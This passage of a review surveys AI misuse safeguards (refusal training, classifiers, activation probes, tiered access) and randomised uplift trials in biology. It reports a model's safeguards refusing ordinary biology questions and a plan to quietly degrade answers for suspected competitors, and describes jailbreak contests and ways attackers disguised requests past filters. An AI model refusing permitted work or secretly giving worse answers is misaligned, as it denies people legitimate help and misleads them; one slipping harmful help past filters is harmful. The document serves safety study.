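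The method has drawbacks. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illegal acts, though OpenAI thinks these were probably less severe. People who mean harm may also get a general answer where they once got a refusal, which could help someone who lacks only an overview. Honest specialists can also be denied details they need. For example, GPT-5 withheld the fireworks figures that o3 had supplied and referred professionals to safety standards and manufacturers' data. Scoring each answer separately also misses answers that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

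Other companies' models also offer alternatives. In *SAGE* (2026), two Claude and two Gemini models redirected users to something safe at least 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did so between 63 and 89 per cent of the time, and two smaller GPT-5 models between 44 and 55 per cent. None of the eight complied with more than 3.3 per cent of harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would avoid replacing a refusal with a partial answer.

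### Harmless tasks on harmful texts

Refusal training mostly concerns what a user asks the model to do, but a user can also supply a harmful text and ask for something ordinary, such as a translation. Chu, Qu and colleagues tested nine models on such requests in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026). They had a model without safety training write texts in ten categories, including hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They combined each text with nine tasks, which gave 12,213 replies per model, and labeled the replies with the same classifier.

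| Task | Harmful replies, average of nine models (%) |
|---|---|
| Translating the text | 51.2 |
| Summarising it | 40.0 |
| Explaining it | 35.2 |
| Writing a story from it | 32.5 |
| Polishing it | 31.9 |
| Extending it | 26.8 |
| Writing material to spread it | 14.5 |
| Writing in its style | 9.5 |
| Writing on its topic | 7.1 |

Models gave harmful replies most often on tasks that reuse the supplied text and least often on tasks that draw mainly on the model's own knowledge. Averaged over all tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful replies in 4 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 36 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 per cent and Qwen3 in 44 per cent. The older GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-5.2, with harmful replies in 22 per cent of cases. The rate also depended on the type of text, with a graphically violent text drawing a harmful reply on about five of the nine tasks and a hateful text on about one.

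Chu and colleagues suggest that safety training contains too few cases of this kind. They read 500 examples from a large public set of training dialogues, and none resembled translating a harmful text. In a smaller test with 94 hateful texts, they told six models to check the texts for safety before translating them. The share of harmful replies fell below 5 per cent in five models and from 100 to 28 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models could recognise the harm when told to look for it, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

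It is less clear that models should refuse such tasks. Chu and colleagues compare the models to professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down material that could harm the public. But a court interpreter or a content moderator may need an accurate translation of a threat. A faithful translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, so the classifier will tend to flag it whatever the purpose. The user already has the text, and the model mostly translates or clarifies it. That could still help someone spread propaganda. The experiment did not use technical instructions for weapons, so it doesn't show how often models would translate those.

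### What a grader counts

All these rates depend on how a person, or more often a program, classifies each reply. The simplest graders search for typical refusal phrases, as one version of AIMS's *OR-Bench* does. Jordan compared phrase matching with the joint verdict of two grading models. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33 per cent, against 21 per cent from the grading models, because the model often began with an apology or similar phrase and then answered. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7 per cent, against 11.5 per cent, because that model refused in more conversational language.

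Language models are better at classifying such replies, but they disagree about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models grade the same replies. The two graders' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated across the tested models, at 0.99, but their compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. For one Llama model, one grader put the compliance rate at 0.11 per cent and the other at 1.12 per cent. Most disagreements involved replies that gave partial or indirect help, or that helped after a warning. The ranking of models by compliance, including Qwen's advantage over Llama, is therefore less certain than the ranking by over-refusal.

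One of the researchers also checked 50 replies on which the graders were said to disagree, and reportedly agreed with one grader on 47 and with the other on 41. These counts add up to 88, but they could total at most 50 if the graders had disagreed on every reply, so the check does little to show which grader is more reliable.

Graders also differ in whether they require an answer to be any good. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) includes instructions modelled on SORRY-Bench that tell the grader to ignore accuracy and count a poor attempt as compliance. This is reasonable for studying willingness to help, but it overstates the help that users get. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures willingness and help separately for requests to write social media posts that promote false or manipulative claims. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every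 time, but only 45 per cent of its replies kept the claim at full strength, and another 35 per cent toned it down. Even a full-strength post may persuade nobody, and a confident but wrong account of an alarm system may leave a burglar worse off than a refusal would.

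## Experiments on filters that screen requests and answers

With refusal training, the model that decides whether to refuse is the same one a user may be trying to persuade. A filter adds a separate check. Some filters examine single words, and others examine a whole request, an answer, the model's activations or an account's history.

### Word lists

A word list blocks any text that contains a listed term. It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a text. It catches a careless request that names a nerve agent but misses the same request phrased without a listed term. It also blocks a student's essay on the First World War if it names a listed weapon.

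A longer word list catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and a shorter list does the reverse. A list that included "lock", "alarm" and "holiday" might catch some burglars, but it would also flag many homeowners. Word lists are more useful for choosing which texts a better program should check, which is how O'Brien and colleagues used theirs on training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast program picks out messages about biology and a second program, which needs more computation, checks only those.

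### Classifiers trained from written rules

A trained classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned to label texts. It can detect meaning that no single word carries, but it needs many labelled examples, which are slow to collect by hand.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the training examples from written rules instead. The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for the entries on both lists. The researchers then used software to translate and paraphrase these texts and to rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on the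 requests and another on the answers. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples.

Without the examples based on the allowed list, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same limit on false positives. The list also contained phishing, identity theft and planning an assassination, because Anthropic wanted the classifiers to block only chemical weapons. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a filter could tell a burglar's requests from a locksmith's.

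The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore show users a reply as it is generated and stop it partway through.

Anthropic first had people try to break a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. The ten questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary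 traffic to Claude, so it was far too strict to use.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95 per cent with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. They also increased the computing needed by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they are not direct evidence about this version.

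The error rate also varies widely with the kind of question, which an average over all traffic does not show. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a standard exam collection, but 26 per cent of those in a harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors, so the small ones may make some of these errors because they have learned too little chemistry.

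In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the work, reports that 339 people took part and together spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test made attacks easier because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real weapon-builder could learn only by trying it out, and because Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

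An imperfect filter can still do a lot against a long procedure. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a novice completes each step with probability 0.95 if the answer is fully detailed and 0.5 if it has half the detail. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60 per cent of the steps and half on the rest. The average chance per step is then

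0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

If the chance of completing a single step falls from 95 to 77 per cent, the chance of finishing a ten-step procedure falls from 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) to 7 per cent (0.77¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, since real steps depend on one another and people can ask again after a mistake.

### A second model as judge

A provider can also skip the training and ask a language model whether a text is harmful. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each model and had both models judge them. They put the question about harm either before or after each reply.

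| Judge | Writer of the replies | Harmful replies caught (%) | Harmless replies flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96 / 98 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96 / 98 | 42 / 9 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 38 |

*Question before the text first, question after the text second.*

Both judge models flagged nearly all the harmful replies, but Llama 2 also flagged many harmless ones, including one about opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end of the prompt removed at least half of these errors.

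Phute and colleagues concluded that the method cut successful attacks to virtually zero, but their test was easy. They hand-picked Llama 2's harmful replies for being explicit, and the attacks were designed to fool only the model that wrote the reply, not the judge. The 50 harmless replies were also too few to show that a judge is ready for use. A judge that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless texts would still clear all 50 about one time in 13.

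Using a full-sized model to check every answer is expensive. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger Claude model that judged texts using instructions alone or instructions and up to 32 examples. The classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Small differences in the false positive rate matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 49,995 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the requests it flags are harmful.

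The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

πt ÷ [πt + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate. Raising t from 95 to 100 per cent would add 50 correct flags, while halving f would remove about 25,000 wrong ones. Llama Guard 3, which flagged 7 per cent of the safe messages in Zhao and colleagues' test on real conversations, would wrongly flag about 700,000 requests on this service.

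Staff could not check so many flags by hand, since even the 50,945 in the example would take almost 850 hours at a minute each. The provider can instead send the flagged requests to a second, more accurate classifier and refuse only those it also flags. Suppose the second classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Design | Sent to second classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are right |
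|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | None | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Two classifiers, strict first stage | 50,945 | About 900 | About 500 | 64% |
| Two classifiers, lenient first stage | 500,940 | About 940 | About 5,000 | 16% |

In the middle row, the first classifier is the one from the example. Adding the second removes 99 per cent of the wrongful blocks but lets about 50 more harmful requests through. The last row assumes a first classifier that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. This catches most of those extra harmful requests but increases the cost and the number of wrongful blocks.

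These gains depend on the second classifier correcting the first one's mistakes, and it would add almost nothing if both went wrong on the same requests. The first classifier has already flagged the harmless requests that reach the second, such as questions from toxicologists, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent on them is hard to achieve.

### Detectors on the model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues used two stages in the 2026 successor to Constitutional Classifiers. The earlier system checked requests and answers separately, so some attackers hid a request inside harmless material or had the model disguise its answer. The successor replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the filter cost 50 per cent more to run. The disguises also made the model less useful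 to the attacker, and two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent.

To save money, the final version first checks every exchange with a detector on the model's own activations, called a linear probe. At each token it computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations from all layers, w a list of weights learned from labelled exchanges, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it. Like Zhao and colleagues' detector, the probe adds very little work. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 20,000 times less calculation per token than a small separate classifier would need.

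Unlike that detector, the probe learns from far more than 200 examples and keeps checking while the model writes. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, only about 1.4 per cent produced a harmful answer that the probe failed to flag. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A provider would also need to train a new probe for each model, because activations differ between models.

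When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's and classifier's scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that each can correct some of the other's mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
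|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the more than 1,700 hours of human testing covered by the last row, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The version tested may still be no safer than the one in the row above, because at the rate testers found weaknesses in that one, the same number of attempts would have turned up only about two. The version in the row above also did better against paid volunteers than against expert testers outside the reward programme, who found universal jailbreaks for it but needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

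The refusal figure for the probe system comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recorded the filter's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic. Out of 10 million requests, 550,000 would go to the second stage and 5,000 would be flagged. If only 1,000 of those requests were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

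Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the new design adds about 1 per cent to computation and cuts refusals by 87 per cent. The 87 per cent is measured against the 2025 refusal figure of 0.38 per cent, which came from a different set of classifiers. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the older design in the table, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the new one, so the reduction in computation is the clearer improvement.

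### Conversations and accounts

A provider has to keep records to find a project that someone has spread over many exchanges. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. The company doubts that anyone can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and wants to make developing them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them widely.

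An account's history also helps identify false alarms. Someone who sends 100 ordinary requests to a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. If the errors are independent, the chance of triggering it three times is about 1 in 50,000, so three flags are much stronger evidence of misuse than one.

But a filter's errors are correlated if the user's job causes them. A chemist who asks ten graduate-level questions, each with the 26 per cent false positive rate that Sharma and colleagues measured, has about an even chance of getting at least three flags. A chemist may therefore draw repeated flags as readily as a poisoner, so a provider has to look for other signs of misuse.

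Concealment is one such sign. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide article relaying a New York Times report, describes several users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026. They had hidden where they were and what their work was for. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can be legitimate, and Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm, but it closed their accounts because the work was sensitive and they had tried to hide it.

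Account review usually comes after the model has answered, so it does more to limit further help than to prevent the first harmful answer. It also takes up staff time, and honest customers have to accept that the provider stores their conversations and may read them. Sun and colleagues showed that someone who spreads a project over accounts the provider cannot connect may escape review. When staff find a serious case, they can suspend the account or, occasionally, tell the police.

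### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names so that it can treat a toxicologist differently from a poisoner who sends the same request. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for biology or cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. At its release in September 2026, it was available only to certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

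On most interfaces, requests that Fable 5.1's cyber filter flags go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user then gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than none, so Anthropic can flag more requests. Such switches happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions with the original Fable 5, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. That rate is far higher than the 0.05 per cent of requests in the earlier trial, though a session can contain many requests and the new filters cover much broader subjects.

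The division also allows finer rules. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in the source code that programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that companies usually distribute. Anthropic reasons that defenders generally have the source code of their own software and attackers often do not. Under this rule, security researchers who test a commercial product without its source code are also refused help, and Anthropic concedes that some people have harmless reasons for examining compiled programs.

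OpenAI similarly limits access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Vetting replaces a guess about each request with one check on the person. This suits a hospital laboratory or a large security firm, but a student, a hobbyist who reports software flaws or a scientist at a small institute abroad may find it much harder to qualify. Vetting also fails if someone steals an approved account or if an approved user has bad intentions.

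### Complaints from people whose work is blocked

The strict filters on Fable 5 annoyed many biologists and doctors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model just after launch, but no longer did so a day or so later. In July, users posted screenshots of flagged questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Derya Unutmaz, a physician, could not get a list of the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and called the safeguards nonsense.

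In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist thought that a history of interest in biology might be enough to make the model refuse everything, and feared that governments would impose similar limits on all models. These are individual cases and opinions, so they cannot show how often the filters went wrong. But Anthropic itself had said that it made the filters broader than it would like to release the model sooner.

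*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the safeguards in August, cutting biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barring virology and toxicology work. Anthropic evidently thought most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The researchers still blocked are those whose questions most resemble a weapon-builder's, and better classifiers will help them least.

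In Anthropic's own tests on security work, Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked far fewer purely defensive programming tasks than Fable 5 did, but still more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

Users can complain about a wrongful block only if they notice it. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic originally planned to quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using Fable 5 to develop rival models. After an outcry from AI researchers, it promised within days to switch such requests openly to Opus 4.8. Attackers can learn from an open switch that a filter has caught their request, but honest researchers can also learn why the answer is poor and report mistakes to the provider.

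## Trials that measure whether people do better with a model

Tests of safeguards measure how many harmful answers get through, but an answer does harm only when someone acts on it. The instructions may be wrong or too hard to follow, and the reader may lack the tools or give up halfway. A burglar who learns from a chatbot how a lock fails still has to open one, and the chatbot has made no difference if he could have learned the same thing from a web search.

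### How a trial isolates uplift

Nobody can observe uplift directly, because the same person cannot do a task for the first time both with a model and without it. Comparing people who choose to use chatbots with people who don't is misleading, because the chatbot users may already be keener or more skilled.

A randomised controlled trial gets round this by letting chance decide who gets the model. If enough people take part, the two groups will be about equally skilled and patient on average, so a gap too large to be luck must come from the model. Researchers often report the gap as a ratio:

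R = share who succeed with the model ÷ share who succeed without it.

If 30 of 100 people succeed with a model and 20 of 100 without, R is 1.5.

The group without the model needs internet access, since anyone planning harm would have it. GAO's covert tests of chatbots had no such group, which led to a dispute over whether the tests showed any gain over web search. Scorers should not know which participants had the model. Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they either set a harmless task that needs similar skills or ask experts to judge a written plan.

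Chatbots are harder to test this way than drugs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines increasingly include AI answers, so the comparison group may get AI help without looking for it. People in that group can also use a chatbot at home or swap notes with the other group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a company may update the model during the trial. It also warns that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. OpenAI, for instance, has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, measured without human participants.

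### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial so far in a physical laboratory took place near Boston between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

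The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no procedure, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of making a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence.

Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four of its members later admitted using some to study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the groups' samples together before anyone measured them. Most of the scores came from laboratory instruments, so they depended less on opinion than scores from a panel of experts would. The providers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is better evidence of what the models could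 offer than of what the filters would have let through.

Four of the 77 people with models finished all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect, so this result does not show that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40 per cent would finish with models and 19 per cent without. Even if models had doubled the odds of finishing (the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing), the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

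The results for individual tasks are slightly more informative. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur in about 2.5 per cent of such trials. This is weak evidence by the standard of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends a threshold of 0.5 per cent for claiming a new effect. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely.

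The results for partial progress were in the same direction. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. The exception was the last step in assembling DNA.

### What the interval allows

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, the three core ones and two others, in one statistical analysis. They estimated that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

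Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would complete a laboratory task with the internet alone. If the ratio is 1.42, about 28 would complete it with a model. The number would be about 15 at the bottom of the interval and about 52 at the top. The data are therefore consistent with models slightly reducing the number of successes, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. The analysis gives an 85.5 per cent chance of at least some benefit. A fivefold gain on a typical task looks very unlikely, at least for these models and these users.

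The estimate of 1.42 applies to only one task. For all three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial also left out other parts of a weapons project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one process, and a model might help more or less with those. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

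### Biology at a computer

A trial that needed no laboratory found much larger gains. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Some were exam questions with a limit of 90 minutes each, and the longest, a design exercise, took up to 13 hours.

Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did the coding and design tasks, and each normally worked in one randomly assigned condition. Alternating lets researchers compare the same person's results with and without models, but most of the written results depend on just ten people.

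Average accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices without models and over 17 per cent for those with them, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 per cent. By the same calculation, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12 to 27 per cent with models.

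On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the novices had more time than the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and this may explain part of the novices' lead.

Models alone often did even better than novices who could consult them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3 per cent. A novice can overrule a correct answer, ask a muddled question or pick the wrong model when two disagree, and about half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On a very hard general exam, novices with models scored 27.8 per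 cent, higher than the best model's 21.1 per cent alone. However, that comparison covered only 18 questions, and a few participants had found questions from the exam posted online.

The design exercise was the only set of tasks in which people did no better with a model. They scored 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. That would fit OpenAI's earlier conclusion that the danger of GPT-4 came from information that is public but hard to find, but the evidence here is only one exercise with about 15 people.

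Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The evidence does not fully support their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because the figure comes from what participants happened to write about their work, and many exam questions may not have triggered a safeguard. When the researchers gave four models the design exercise directly, two refused most or all of it.

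### Why the two trials differ

Some of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises because the two figures use different measures. In the laboratory, for example, the gain in growing cells was 1.25 as a ratio of success rates but 1.79 as a ratio of odds. When both trials are compared as ratios of success rates, the gains are about 3.5 and 1.4, which is still a large difference.

Hands-on skill probably explains much of it. A person growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy, and text is a poor way to teach this. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one.

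The tasks also differed in how much of the work a model could do by itself. A model can answer an exam question in full, so the user only has to copy the answer. In the laboratory it could supply a procedure, but someone then had to carry it out over days or weeks, and one mistake could ruin the experiment. Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. A novice who can't recognise such an error finds out only when the experiment fails. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, when people with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

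How well people question a model may also matter. Some participants in the computer trial had experience of testing language models, while those in the laboratory trial had a four-hour course. Using a model more did not help by itself, since heavy users in the laboratory were no more successful at growing cells than light users. Neither trial trained some participants better in prompting than others, so we don't know how much a skilled user would have gained.

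### Earlier trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) compares both trials with earlier ones. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The comparison includes a trial by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and several by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure.

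| Trial | People | Type of task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | Mid-2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written tasks | GPT-4 | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plans | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | Claude | No evidence of a gain |
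| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | Laboratory work | o1 | Too few people to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems at a computer | Mostly mid-2025 | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 | No significant gain in finishing |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans | An unreleased model | Material gain for one of four weapon types |

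RAND's trial is now mainly of historical interest. Its teams planned a biological attack, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some without. The difference in how viable their plans were had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large would appear in 64 per cent of such trials if the models had no effect. With only 15 teams, the trial could have missed a considerable gain from using the models.

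Clear gains on written work first appear in the table with the models of 2025. Better models are a likely cause, but the tasks, the scoring and the number of people also changed, so the table cannot show how much of the increase is due to the models.

### When is a gain large enough to matter?

A developer still has to decide how large a gain should delay a release or require stronger safeguards. Many companies have promised to act if a model gives novices substantial help towards such weapons, without settling how to measure that help. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, propose setting the test in advance.

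They first define who counts as a novice. For most types of weapon, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. They argue that someone who knows nothing could not act on the model's advice and that an expert would not need it. They then specify which parts of a plan participants must write and which measures experts will use to score it.

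A gain counts as "material" only if it meets two conditions on the same measure. It must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, the usual 5 per cent threshold becomes 0.25 per cent for each. The gain must also be at least a tenth of the scale, such as 10 points out of 100. Both conditions apply separately to people who write a plan from scratch with the model and to people who write a plan without it and then revise it with the model.

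Further criteria concern the quality of the help. Experts must rate at least 10 per cent of the instruction as equal to that of a specialist teacher, and more than 70 per cent of the plans must draw on technical instructions from the model. The experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success must also exceed thresholds based on real plots. The model crosses the overall threshold only if it meets every criterion.

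Gupta and colleagues tested this with 527 people and an unreleased model. Experts who did not know which plans had help from the model rated some instruction as expert-level for all four types of weapon, but the model's help made a material difference only for radiological weapons. The developer then added training examples and updated its content filter, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

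Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But these particular rules are open to objection, because people who revised a plan with the model also had an extra four-hour session, and no group revised a plan without it. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Requiring a gain of at least a tenth of the scale can have the opposite effect. If a model raised a plan's chance of success from 3 to 9 per cent, the chance would triple, but the gain of 6 percentage points would not count as material. A developer worried about rare disasters might care a great deal about that increase.

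The thresholds taken from real plots vary widely between weapons. In the records that Gupta and colleagues used, people released the agent in about 55 per cent of chemical plots but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones, or 7 per cent, so a radiological plan can meet this criterion with a much lower estimated chance of success. The criterion also covers only plans written with the model, so a plan could meet it even if it would have been just as good without the model.

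A result below the threshold also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a very small trial will almost never find a significant gain, whatever the model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore recommends that developers state what a trial was too small to detect. Reporting an interval, as Hong and colleagues did, does this better than reporting "no significant uplift".

### The missing trials

Gupta and colleagues list no laboratory trial with models from 2026. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and used GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about materials or guide a novice better from photographs, but a trial from 2025 cannot measure either. Part of the problem is that Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, by which time the companies had released newer models.

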